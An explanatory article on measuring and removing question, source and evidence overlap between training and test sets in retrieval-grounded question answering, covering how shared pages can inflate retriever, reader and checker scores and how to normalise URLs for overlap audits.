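# Source and evidence overlap between training and test sets in retrieval-grounded question answering: how to measure it and remove it

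## What removing duplicate questions does and does not check

In retrieval-grounded question answering, a system searches a document collection such as Wikipedia, and a language model answers the question from what the search returned instead of from its trained weights alone. Researchers train these systems on one part of a dataset of questions for which people have already found the answers, and test them on another. Before trusting the test score, they usually check that no test question repeats a training question. That check does not cover the web pages used to answer the questions, and the two parts often share pages.

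A single record shows what there is to compare. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, built a dataset from queries that people had typed into Google. One of its records looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | what color was john wilkes booth's hair |
| Answer | jet-black |
| Source URL | the address of the Wikipedia page "John Wilkes Booth" |
| Evidence passage | a paragraph on Booth's looks, which includes the words "had jet-black hair" |

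An annotator received the question and the Wikipedia page, picked out a paragraph with enough information to answer the question, and marked the answer in it. This paragraph is the evidence passage, which the dataset records as supporting the answer. The source URL is the page's web address.

Several parts of a system can learn from records like this one. The retriever searches a document collection and returns passages for a question. The reader is the language model that writes the answer from the question and those passages. Search agents look things up several times before answering, so they also have a search policy that decides what to search for next and when to stop. Often one model serves as both policy and reader. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, trained a four-billion-parameter model this way and left its retriever fixed. Some developers also train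 an answer checker, a model whose grades can serve as a reward in training. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes one that judges whether the sources an agent found support its answer. The index is the document collection the retriever can search at test time. It has no weights to train, but it may well contain the pages that supplied the training questions.

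### Why people compare questions

A held-out test should estimate how well a system will answer questions it has not seen. The estimate fails most obviously when a test question was also in the training set, because a system that has stored the answer can give it without searching or reading anything. Comparing questions is also easy because every dataset has a question field, whereas the standard open-domain version of Natural Questions keeps only question-answer pairs, with no page or passage to compare. This ease probably explains much of the popularity of removing duplicate questions.

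*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) established this check. It examined Natural Questions, TriviaQA (questions from trivia websites) and WebQuestions (search queries whose answers are entries in the Freebase database). All three datasets were split at random and none contained an exact duplicate question, so a string comparison would not have flagged any of them.

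Lewis and colleagues drew 1,000 question-answer pairs from each test set. For each pair, a program collected up to 50 training questions whose answer matched the test answer, contained it, or was contained in it. Three expert annotators then searched these for a paraphrase of the test question with the same answer. If the program found no training questions with a matching answer, it marked the test question as free of overlap without human review. On 100 examples that two people labelled, they agreed 93% of the time.

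The annotators found a duplicate training question for 32.5% of the sampled test questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. Of 100 overlapping pairs examined more closely, 81 differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". An even larger share of test questions, between 58% and 72%, had an answer that also occurred in training.

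Lewis and colleagues then broke down the scores of existing systems by type of overlap. The figures below are the percentages of systems' answers on Natural Questions that exactly matched an accepted answer.

| System | All questions | Question repeated in training | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (reads 100 retrieved documents) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
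| Retrieval-Augmented Generation | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| Dense Passage Retrieval | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B, no documents | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, no documents | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copy the answer of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The program in the bottom row only looks up the nearest training question, so it cannot answer anything new. It still scored the same on repeated questions as Dense Passage Retrieval, a full system with a retriever and a reader. Across systems and datasets, the average gap in score between repeated and non-repeated questions was 63 percentage points in the 2020 preprint and 61 in the version that Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel published in 2021.

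Memorisation should not be taken to explain the whole gap. Repeated questions tend to be common ones, and Lewis and colleagues expected frequent answers, such as countries and public figures, to be scarcer among the questions with no overlap. The questions in the last column are therefore probably harder for reasons unrelated to training. We can't tell how much harder, because every system in the table had access to the training questions. But BART's drop from 67.6% to 0.8% is far too large for rare answers to explain, and it justifies removing repeated questions.

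### Paraphrases that slip through

Removing duplicate questions proved difficult in ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" that call for paragraph-length answers. Its makers had tried to remove repeats using TF-IDF similarity, which measures shared words and gives rare words more weight. To test how well that had worked, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, used their own retriever to find the seven training questions most similar to each validation question. Three crowdworkers rated each pair as a paraphrase, a different question on a similar topic, or neither. Of 300 validation questions, 81% had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all had at least one training question on a similar topic.

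The crowdworkers agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the researchers checked the labels by hand afterwards. An automatic paraphrase classifier found far fewer repeats than people did. Of the same 300 questions, people marked 81% as repeats and the classifier marked 46%. It flagged 43.6% of the full validation set. The classifier often missed paraphrases with very different wording or grammar, so a low figure from such a tool may understate the overlap.

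Going by the classifier's labels, the top retrieved document was the right one for 17.0% of overlapping questions and 10.4% of the others. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with reference answers, was nearly the same for both groups (24.6 against 24.2). But Krishna and colleagues also showed that this measure is nearly useless for long answers, so little can be concluded from the small difference. A more informative result is that copying the longest answer from the seven similar training questions beat two published retrieval systems on the same measure. Krishna and colleagues suggested holding out whole genres or domains, such as all the sports questions, which goes well beyond deleting duplicates.

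### What a careful check looks like in 2026

Most current checks still compare questions. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports removing 14 test entries whose normalised text matched a training question, and warns that this method does not detect paraphrases. *Dr. Free* (2026) searches more broadly, for pairs of questions that share an answer and at least 60% of their distinct words. Only 25 of 51,713 test questions had such a match in *Dr. Free*'s own training data. The same search found 1,108 similar pairs and 14 exact repeats in the training set of Search-R1, an earlier search agent.

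Search-R1's training mix is still in use. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) describes the same setup, with 169,615 training questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and a test that includes held-out questions from both. The 2020 findings therefore apply to today's agents too. The 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions alone should contain roughly 1,170 repeats at the rate Lewis and colleagues' annotators found. The count of 1,108 across seven test sets therefore looks like an undercount, although the margin of error on a sample of 1,000 leaves some doubt.

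A more thorough example comes from nuclear engineering. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) fine-tuned an open model on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's question banks and tested it on fourteen past exams. Repeats were certain because the Commission took 40 of the 50 questions in each exam directly from the banks, adapted five from bank questions and wrote five new ones. To find the repeats, Hwang and colleagues converted every question to lower case and kept only its letters and digits. They then removed the 711 of 4,289 bank items whose text matched a test question.

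They then looked for overlap that the rule could not catch. Of the 697 test questions they scored, 124 had no exact match in the banks. They compared each of these with every training question by its three-character sequences. Sixty-two had a similarity above 0.90 to some training question, and another 31 fell between 0.75 and 0.90. Some of these pairs were near-identical and others were real modifications. Leaving out all 93 questions changed the best configuration's accuracy from 79.77% to 79.80% and the number of papers it passed from eight to nine.

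That is decent evidence that leftover reworded questions did not raise the score, and few evaluations offer as much. Hwang and colleagues conclude that their scores measure generalisation to unseen questions. The test questions were unseen, but the pages behind them may not have been. At test time the model searched seven volumes of Department of Energy handbooks, and its training explanations were written by a stronger model that was given passages from the same seven volumes. The study does not compare the handbook passages behind the training questions with those behind the test questions.

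This may have mattered, because with fixed-size passages, retrieval added 10.3 points to the original model's accuracy but only 4.2 points to the fine-tuned model's. Hwang and colleagues infer that fine-tuning had already supplied much of the handbook knowledge. This is not a problem for an assistant that will work from the same handbooks, but it makes the 79.77% figure weaker evidence of how well the assistant would perform at a plant with different manuals.

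### Two questions, one paragraph

The paragraph about John Wilkes Booth's hair also gives his height, and quotes a Civil War reporter, George Alfred Townsend, who likened his curls to a Corinthian capital. Suppose a dataset contains these two invented questions, the first in training and the second in the test set:

- How tall was the man who shot Abraham Lincoln? (5 feet 8 inches)
- Which Civil War reporter compared an actor's curls to a Corinthian capital? (George Alfred Townsend)

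The questions have no words in common, so neither exact matching nor word similarity would flag them as duplicates. A paraphrase classifier or a human reader shouldn't flag them either, because the questions are about different things. Lewis and colleagues' annotators would not have seen the pair, because their program collected only training questions whose answers were similar to the test question's. Yet a system trained on the height question may have had the reporter's name in its training input.

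Three separate terms are needed to describe this. **Question overlap** means that a test question repeats or paraphrases a training question. **Source overlap** means that a test question relies on a page that a training question also relies on. **Evidence overlap** means that a test question relies on a passage whose text also supports a training question, whatever the address of the page. Each can occur without the others. With the height question in training, and the Booth paragraph on Wikipedia as its evidence, four possible test questions come out as follows:

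| Test question | Where its evidence comes from | Question overlap | Source overlap | Evidence overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was John Wilkes Booth's height? | a separate biography with its own wording | yes | no | no |
| Which Civil War reporter compared an actor's curls to a Corinthian capital? | the same Wikipedia paragraph | no | yes | yes |
| In which theatre did Booth shoot the president? | another paragraph of the same Wikipedia page | no | yes | no |
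| Which Civil War reporter compared an actor's curls to a Corinthian capital? | a copy of the paragraph on another website | no | no | yes |

A question check detects only the case in the top row. The others are common in real datasets. Every question in Natural Questions is unique under exact matching, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that 79% of the Wikipedia pages in their development set (a held-out set for use while building a system) also appear in the training set. Huang and colleagues report no repeated question in their search-agent data, although 507 of 1,200 development questions share evidence with training. Deleting identical passages as well can still leave shared sentences. After removing exact question and passage matches, *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) found sentences shared with training in 29.5% of HotpotQA's question groups and 97.8% of those in MuSiQue,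 a dataset whose questions each combine several facts. A few dataset builders split by source from the start. In *CMT-RAG* (2026), the titles of the supporting documents help decide which side of the split a dialogue falls on.

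## How a shared source can raise a score when no question repeats

A developer can remove every repeated or reworded question and still leave the question about John Wilkes Booth's height in the training set and the one about his curls in the test set. Training on the first can then help with the second in five ways, which the table lists by the part of the system that changes. A *seen* question is a test question whose page or passage also supports a training question, and an *unseen* question has no such link. In a closed-book test, the system answers questions without being given any documents.

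| Route | What changes | What to expect on seen questions | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page preference | Retriever or search policy | The right passage ranks higher, with no such gain for a keyword search | Freezing the retriever and the search policy |
| Stored facts | Reader | Higher closed-book score, even on facts that no training question asked about | Freezing the reader |
| Better guesses | Reader | Higher closed-book score, but only where answers or names recur | Freezing the reader |
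| Learned verdicts | Answer checker | Correct verdicts even with the question and answer hidden | Freezing the answer checker |
| Tuned settings | The developer's choices | A lower score if the developer picks settings on fresh pages instead | A development set with pages of its own |

Freezing a component means leaving its weights unchanged while the rest of the system trains. Freezing helps only if the component was not already trained on the same dataset.

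### A trained retriever comes to favour certain pages

A dense retriever turns questions and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors best match the question's. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) set the usual pattern, in which one network encodes questions, another encodes passages, and the score of a pair is the dot product of the two vectors, *q·p*.

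Training runs in batches of 128 questions. For each question, the passage that answers it competes with the passages that answer the other 127, and with a passage that shares many of the question's words but lacks the answer. BM25, a keyword-matching formula with no trained weights, supplies that last one. The loss for a question *q* with correct passage *p⁺* is

$$L = -\log P(p^+ \mid q), \qquad P(p^+ \mid q) = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot p^+}}{\sum_{p} e^{\,q\cdot p}}$$

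where the sum runs over all the competing passages. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*, derive gradients for this family of losses. With one correct passage, the gradient with respect to its score is *P* − 1. A training step of size η therefore moves the passage's vector by roughly η(1 − *P*)*q*, towards the question. The step is large when the retriever gave the passage little chance and fades as the retriever gets it right.

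For a test question *q′* that relies on the same passage, the step changes the passage's score by roughly η(1 − *P*)(*q·q′*). The questions about Booth's height and his curls both concern a figure of the American Civil War era, so their vectors probably point in partly similar directions. If they do, training on the height question also raises the Booth paragraph's score for the question about his curls.

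Karpukhin and colleagues made up to 40 passes over 58,880 training questions from Natural Questions. Their index held about 21 million passages, so fewer than 0.3% of them were ever used as the correct answer in training. A test question that relies on one of those passages has an advantage over one that relies on any other. But training also makes the passage encoder better at encoding passages it never trained on, because it uses the same weights for every passage.

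Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found some evidence of the head start in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They tested this retriever on simple questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" and grouped people and things by how many Wikipedia links point to them, which removes much of the advantage of fame. Within these groups, the retriever generally did better on names from its training questions than on random names. This result is about names rather than pages, but most Wikipedia pages are about one named thing.

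Freezing one of the retriever's two encoders probably weakens this effect without eliminating it. Sciavolino and colleagues trained the retriever further on birthplace facts that had no words in common with the test facts. Before this training, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 25.4% of test questions. Updating only the passage encoder raised that to 72.8%, and updating only the question encoder raised it to 45.4%. These gains did not come from shared pages, but they show that either encoder can learn a good deal while the other stays fixed. *Encoder Adaptation of Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) also suggests that the passage encoder matters more. On most datasets, borrowing a passage encoder from a retriever trained on other data reduced accuracy more than borrowing a question encoder did.

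Even when the whole retriever is frozen, a search agent's trained policy can still learn to search for "John Wilkes Booth" whenever a question mentions an actor and the Civil War. I know of no direct measurement of this effect, but its possibility is why the table also lists a frozen policy as a requirement.

The effect is far stronger in generative retrievers, which are language models that write out a page's identifier, such as its title or a string of numbers, instead of comparing vectors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* that a dense retriever stores the document collection as separate vectors, while a generative one stores it in the model's own weights. Training raises the probability of each token of the right identifier, and the identifier of a page left out of training is never trained this way.

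In *Computed, not Memorized*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) withheld from training 40% of the pages in a version of Natural Questions. NCI, a generative retriever with numeric identifiers, ranked the right page first for 68.83% of questions about pages in training and 0.07% of questions about withheld pages. BM25 scored about 36% on both groups, so the questions about withheld pages were not harder. The lack of training questions explains only part of NCI's drop, because the withheld pages were also left out of the stage in which the model learns which identifier belongs to which text.

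Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative Retrieval via Term Set Generation* that identifiers made from a page's own words carry over better to new pages. Another approach is to write artificial training questions for every page in the index. Oussaidene and Boughanem (2026) do this for each selected passage in *PDMR*. This makes the treatment of seen and unseen pages more even, but the score may not hold for pages added later.

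### A reader can store facts from a passage

A reader's training input usually contains a question, some passages and the answer. The passages hold many facts besides that answer, and some of those facts answer test questions. How often this happens depends heavily on the dataset. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a biology benchmark in which models predict a held-out measurement from related ones. In one domain, 0.6% of test items had a target measurement that also appeared as evidence in a training or validation item. The share was 10.1% in another domain and 53.2% in a third, on genetic associations.

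Whether the reader stores these extra facts depends partly on which tokens the training loss covers. A loss over every input token trains the reader to reproduce the whole passage, including the name of the reporter who admired Booth's curls, while a loss over only the answer doesn't directly train it to reproduce the rest. Anyone judging an evaluation therefore needs to know which loss was used.

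In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment very similar to the Booth example. They had a language model write twelve question-answer pairs about each of 150 Wikipedia articles and told it not to ask the same thing twice. For each article, eight pairs went into the training set, and the other four, three factual questions and a true-or-false item, went into the test set. They trained a separate adapter for each article. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, attached here to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose own weights stayed fixed.

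They tested each adapter in three ways:

- **Open-book:** the prompt contains the article and a test question.
- **Closed-book:** the prompt contains only the question.
- **Cloze:** the prompt contains a sentence with a blank for the missing fact, and no article.

The cloze test matters because no adapter trained on sentences of that form, so an adapter that has only learned what answers should look like gains little on it. Pulici and colleagues scored the open-book and closed-book answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored the cloze test by recall of the missing words on the three factual items. They also varied what the adapters read in training.

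| Training material | Open-book F1 | Closed-book F1 | Cloze recall, compared with no adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no adapter) | 0.504 | 0.320 | – |
| The article and its eight questions | 0.822 | 0.399 | +0.094 |
| The eight questions alone | 0.773 | 0.426 | −0.132 |
| The article with another article's questions | 0.686 | 0.428 | +0.056 |
| The eight questions with another article's text | 0.424 | 0.456 | −0.028 |

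The 0.424 in the bottom row is low because the open-book prompt for that row contained the wrong article, as it did in training. The cloze figure in the same row is too close to zero to count as a loss.

Adapters trained on an article and its questions gained 0.318 in the open-book test. Most of this gain came from skill at finding answers in a supplied text. When Pulici and colleagues swapped in an adapter trained on a different article, it kept 82% of the open-book gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 87%) but only 2% of the cloze gain (−19% to 17%). The full open-book gain in that comparison was 0.330, so training on the right article added about 0.06. This is a fair estimate of the inflation in this set-up, the part of the score that would disappear if the adapter had not trained on the source of the test questions. When the swapped-in adapter came from an article in the same field, the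 gain from training on the right article was smaller and could have been zero.

Training did store facts in the weights, though. Cloze recall clearly rose only for adapters trained on the article's full content, either in its original wording or in a plain rewrite. Adapters trained on a list of six facts extracted from the article showed no clear gain.

Adapters trained on the right questions paired with the wrong article got the highest closed-book score, but they recalled no more than the unadapted model in the cloze test. Pulici and colleagues conclude that answering in the trained format raises closed-book scores. A higher closed-book score after training is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored facts. Comparing seen and unseen questions within one trained system is a better test, because a familiar format should help with both.

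These adapter results could overstate or understate the effect in an ordinary reader. Each adapter went over its eight training texts about a thousand times with a loss on every token, which is much heavier exposure than most readers get. But the open-book prompt always contained the right article, whereas a real retriever sometimes misses it, and then stored facts may be all the reader has. Training on many pages at once does not obviously erase the facts. A single adapter trained on 16 to 32 articles together kept 94% of the cloze gain (interval 70% to 139%), but nobody has run this test with the thousands of pages in a typical training set. The model had also probably read these Wikipedia articles in pretraining, so the cloze gains measure what the adapters added to partly familiar material.

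Pulici and colleagues also report a mistake that anyone repeating this comparison could make. A software default cut training texts at 1,024 tokens, and the questions and answers came after the article, so for 44% of the articles, every training example lost its whole answer. In the open-book test, adapters trained on questions alone then appeared to beat those trained with the article by 0.168, but they trailed by 0.049 once the full texts were restored.

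Stored facts can also change how an agent behaves. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two versions of a search agent that had the same accuracy, although one searched and read while the other ignored the search tool and answered from memory. Logging whether each version searched, and whether its answer appeared in what it found, would distinguish them.

Deleting the evidence from the index is a less reliable check, because an agent that has stored answers may still score low. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% with no documents and 8.0% when it could search an index stripped of all supporting documents. The irrelevant results seem to have led it away from answers it already had.

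### Shared answers make guessing easier

Questions about the same page tend to involve the same people and places. If a reader is trained on several questions about Lincoln's assassination, with answers that include "Ford's Theatre" and "John Wilkes Booth", it can give those answers to a new question about the assassination without having memorized any sentence from the page.

This may partly explain why, in Lewis and colleagues' results, BART answering without documents did better on new questions whose answers had appeared in training. But frequent answers are also easier to guess.

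Guessing and stored facts both predict a higher closed-book score on seen questions, but they predict different results on questions whose answers no training question had. For example, the name of Booth's admirer, George Alfred Townsend, is in the paragraph but not among the training answers. A reader that produces the name without documents has stored it, from the paragraph or from elsewhere. If the reader has only become better at guessing, its score on such questions should not rise, and its mistakes should often be answers to other questions about the same page.

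Pulici and colleagues trained adapters on questions alone, so the adapters had no article to store. Their closed-book F1 rose by 0.106 while their cloze recall fell. The rise may come partly from better guessing and partly from familiarity with the format, but the experiment can't separate the two. Guessing probably matters little when the model is given the evidence. In an open-book comparison on 120 pairs of articles, adapters trained on the target article's questions without its text gained 0.242. Adapters trained on the text and questions of a different article gained 0.273, so practice at reading helped at least as much as knowing the target article's other questions.

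### An answer checker can learn a verdict for each passage

If the Booth paragraph appears several times in an answer checker's training data, always with the verdict "supported", the checker can learn to approve any claim that cites it. It would then approve even an unsupported claim, such as that Booth had red hair. If the paragraph does support most of the test claims that cite it, the checker will still score well on them.

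Most of the evidence for such shortcuts comes from fact-checking, where models judge claims against documents. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that on FEVER, a popular dataset of claims, models that saw only the claim did nearly as well as the best models that also read the evidence. *FEVEROUS* (2021) reports that a claim-only model reached about 62% accuracy on FEVER, compared with 33% for always choosing the most common verdict. The FEVEROUS team watched for such patterns during the annotation of their newer dataset, where the claim-only model reached 58%, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common verdict.

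These shortcuts lay in the wording of the claims, so they aren't evidence that checkers memorise passages. The natural test for memorisation is to hide the claim and leave the evidence. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) did this with claims from the website PolitiFact. The evidence-only model did much better than the claim-only one, but some of the evidence gave away the verdict. A fair test for retrieval-grounded systems would compare evidence-only accuracy on passages that were in the checker's training data with accuracy on passages that were not.

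I find the direct evidence on overlap unconvincing so far. *Our Own Jev* (2026) trained models to judge recorded sessions and later found that 56 of its 200 held-out sessions overlapped with training. Leaving those out lowered the trained judges' accuracy by 1.5 to 3.8 points, which may mean the overlap had inflated their scores. However, the overlapping sessions were also easier, and that could account for the whole drop. On one of the three judgements, a model with no such training scored 83.9% on the overlapping sessions and 68.1% on the others, so its accuracy on that judgement falls by about 4.4 points when the overlapping sessions are left out.

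*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) hides the names in 2,795 claims to test whether a language model had been remembering outcomes instead of judging the claims. Hiding names also makes a claim harder to judge, so the paper runs the same test on an older model, GPT-2-XL, as a control. GPT-2-XL's training data predates 97.5% of the claims.

Developers who have to train a checker can keep it from relying on passage familiarity. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* pairs passages that contain an answer with copies in which the answer sentences are replaced by text on the same topic that doesn't answer the question. Because nearly the same passage then appears with both verdicts, the checker has to base its verdict on whether the answer is present. When such a copy can't be made, the negative example is a different passage, so the checker may still rely on familiarity a little.

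How much any of this affects a reported score depends on how the checker is used. A checker that chooses among candidate answers at test time, or grades them, affects the score directly, while one that only supplies rewards in training can affect it only through what the search policy and reader learn.

### Settings chosen on familiar pages

Developers choose learning rates, stopping points and other settings by their results on a development set. If the answers to the development questions come from pages also used in training, a system that relies on having seen those pages will score higher than it would on new pages.

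Karpukhin and colleagues added their trained retriever's score to BM25's, giving their retriever's score a weight of 1.1 because that worked well on development questions. If page preference had raised the trained retriever's score on those questions, the weight that worked best on them would have been too high for new pages. The researchers also set BM25's two parameters on development data, so shared sources can still have some effect on a retriever with no trained weights.

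The same thing can happen in a study built to measure generalisation. Zhang and colleagues tested identifiers made from a page's words. They split the pages into seen and unseen halves and drew all their validation questions from the seen half. This kept the unseen half clean for testing, but they could not tell from validation whether longer training was hurting performance on new pages. A third group of pages, used only for choosing settings, would have solved the problem.

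Shared sources can also raise a score when they link the development and test sets. *Fewer Tokens, More Answers* (2026) compared learning rates for a model that answers questions about driving scenes, using 400 of its 2,511 development questions. The other 2,111 are not an independent test because they come from the same 30 scenes as the 400. The paper acknowledges this and does not call the larger set a test set. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) avoided the problem by sampling 70 whole source contexts, containing 661 facts, and keeping them separate from the test set.

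This route is probably the weakest of the five in most evaluations. Choosing one of eight learning rates carries at most three bits of information about the development set, far too few to store its facts. The risk grows when a developer tries hundreds of configurations and reports the best.

### Does a page help without its questions?

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, makes a serious argument that shared pages hardly matter. Its contamination analysis flagged test examples that shared a run of about thirteen words with the training data, including more than 90% of the examples in three reading-comprehension datasets, QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP. In every match the researchers checked by hand, the training data contained the source text but not the question and answer. They concluded that GPT-3 had gained "only background information" and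 could not have memorised the answer to a specific question.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, especially because these tests put the passage in the prompt, and a model that can read the answer gains little from remembering it. Scores on most other benchmarks also barely changed when the researchers kept only the clean examples. But the three reading datasets had too few clean examples for a proper comparison, so the conclusion about them is based on what the matches looked like rather than on a measurement of how they affected scores.

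A passage that supports an answer often contains that answer, so a model trained on the passage can memorise the answer without ever seeing the question. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) tested GPT-3 and three sizes of LLaMA on passages from QuAC, SQuAD and BoolQ. It compared how well each model predicted these passages with how well it predicted text it had probably memorised and text it had not. All four models showed signs of having memorised the passages, the larger ones more so. However, predicting a passage's wording is easier than answering questions about it.

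Pulici and colleagues come closer to testing the argument with adapters trained on one article's text and a different article's questions. On a cloze test of facts from the article they were trained on, these adapters scored 0.056 higher than the unadapted model (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.097). Training on background text alone can therefore leave answers in the weights, at least after about a thousand repetitions.

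With the article in the prompt, these adapters recovered 59% of the advantage that adapters trained on the article and its own questions had over the unadapted model. In a separate comparison, adapters trained on a different article recovered about 82%. Training on the right article gave no visible open-book benefit here, perhaps because training on questions whose answers were missing from the text had taught the adapters to attend less closely to it. I think this supports the GPT-3 argument in the case it was made for, a reader given the right passage.

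Retrieval-grounded systems mostly fall outside that case. Their training data usually contains questions about the shared pages, though different ones from those in the test, and their readers don't always receive the right passage. The argument also doesn't cover page preference or learned verdicts, because the GPT-3 evaluation had no trained retriever or answer checker.

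## Matching source addresses

Comparing a system's scores on seen and unseen questions requires a rule for deciding whether two records cite the same page. Checking for identical URLs misses some matches because one page often has several addresses. A training record might cite `en.wikipedia.org/wiki/John_Wilkes_Booth`, while a test record cites `en.m.wikipedia.org/wiki/John_Wilkes_Booth#Appearance`, which points to a section of the same article's mobile version. Normalisation rewrites both addresses to a common form so that they match.

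Some rewrites of an address are safe under RFC 3986, the internet standard for addresses (Berners-Lee, *URI Generic Syntax*, 2005). Its rules are designed to avoid false matches, even if that means missing some real ones. An overlap audit needs several rewrites that go beyond these safe ones, and they can occasionally merge different pages.

### The steps in order

| Step | Before | After | Can it merge different pages? |
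|---|---|---|---|
| Put scheme and host in lower case | `HTTPS://Example.ORG/Booth` | `https://example.org/Booth` | No |
| Choose one scheme and host | `http://www.example.org/booth` or `http://m.example.org/booth` | `https://example.org/booth` | Occasionally |
| Remove the trailing slash | `https://example.org/booth/` | `https://example.org/booth` | Occasionally, unless a redirect connects the two |
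| Remove the fragment | `https://example.org/booth#hair` | `https://example.org/booth` | Only on sites where a script uses the fragment to choose the page |
| Remove tracking parameters | `https://example.org/story?id=7&utm_source=email` | `https://example.org/story?id=7` | Rarely, if the list of parameters is short |
| Follow redirects | `https://example.org/old-booth` | `https://example.org/booth` | Yes, when dead pages lead to a home page |
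| Apply the declared canonical address | `https://example.org/page?item=7&sid=1234` | `https://example.org/page?item=7` | Yes, when the declaration is wrong |
| Unwrap archive copies | `https://web.archive.org/web/20190304050607/http://example.org/booth` | `https://example.org/booth`, with the capture date in its own field | It merges different versions of one page |

The original address should be saved before any changes are made, and redirects should be followed from it because a rewritten address may not load. Any address obtained from a redirect, a canonical declaration or an archive copy then needs to go through the earlier steps again.

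The lower-casing step can include a few other changes that the standard allows, such as removing a default port (`:443` for https), decoding percent-encoded letters (`%61` for `a`) and resolving segments like `/./`. It should not change the case of the path, because case can distinguish pages. On Wikipedia, for example, `Red_meat` is an article about food and `Red_Meat` is about a comic strip.

Auditors should publish their own rules for matching addresses, because there is no common convention beyond the standard. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested which addresses the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI treat as the same page. They asked each tool about a page on their own server, changed the address slightly, and asked again about 90 seconds later. If the tool answered correctly without a new request to the server, it had reused its first copy. All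 three tools reused the copy when a fragment was added and fetched the page again when the path was capitalised. Only Anthropic's tool ignored an added tracking parameter, and only xAI's ignored an added trailing slash.

**Hosts and schemes.** `www.example.org` and `example.org` are separate hosts, and their owner could serve different pages from each, but few owners do. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, removed "www." only from the start of a host name, because the same letters can legitimately appear later in the name. Mobile hosts need a rule for each site, since Wikipedia puts its "m" in the middle of the host name. Switching http to https is also usually harmless. *Impact of URI Canonicalization on Memento Count* (2017) found that some archived copies of google.com, vimeo.com and wikipedia.org were only redirects from one scheme to the other.

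**Slashes and fragments.** Berners-Lee's standard allows software to treat `/booth` and `/booth/` as equivalent when the server redirects one to the other. Many projects don't check for the redirect. *BaRA* (2026), a system for collecting web data, removes trailing slashes and a final `/index` from every address before scoring. Removing fragments is less risky, because browsers don't send them to the server and the standard excludes them when software compares addresses for retrieval. The fragment is still worth keeping in a separate field, as it may name the section that contains the evidence.

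**Tracking parameters.** Advertisers and newsletters add tracking parameters to links to identify where a visitor came from. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, lists Google's `utm` parameters and the click identifiers of Meta (`fbclid`) and Microsoft (`msclkid`), and reports that over 70% of websites use such additions to share user data. The safe approach is to delete only the parameters named in a published list. Wikipedia also serves articles at addresses such as `/w/index.php?title=John_Wilkes_Booth`, and deleting everything after the question mark would reduce every article cited in that form to `/w/index.php`. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2026), which describes a crawler for fake shopping sites, removes known tracking parameters but warns that overly strong normalisation can miss distinct pages.

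**Redirects.** Some recorded addresses point to a redirecting service instead of the source. Of the 131,514 citations in Żatuchin's main dataset, 23,027 had a Google redirector as their host. Comparing hosts would make these citations all appear to come from one source. Żatuchin replaced the redirector with the source's host, taken from the dataset's title field, but did not check the replacements by visiting the pages.

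Following redirects can also merge different sources. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) describes 351 archived pages at Library and Archives Canada whose addresses all came to redirect to the main page of the Government of Canada Web Archive. A program that followed those redirects would merge 351 sources into one, creating a false hub page that links unrelated questions. A simple safeguard is to reject any redirect that leads to a home page or to the same place as many unrelated addresses, and to review those cases by hand.

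**Declared canonical addresses.** A page's HTML can declare a canonical address, which is the one its publisher prefers for that content. In *The Canonical Link Relation*, Ohye and Kupke (2012) give the example of a shop page whose address contains an added category and session number, and which declares the plain product address as canonical. *GEO-Flag* (2026), a study of web pages written to attract AI search engines, counts distinct sources by canonical address when a page has one and by extracted address otherwise.

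The declaration is useful but does not prove that two pages match. Ohye and Kupke allow the canonical page to be on another domain and to contain more than the page that points to it. For example, each part of a long article may name a single-page version as canonical. Matching on that address correctly groups the parts as one article, but two questions may still rely on different parts. Publishers also make mistakes, such as declaring page 1 of an article as the canonical version of page 2. An audit should accept a declaration only if the canonical page loads and contains the evidence passage.

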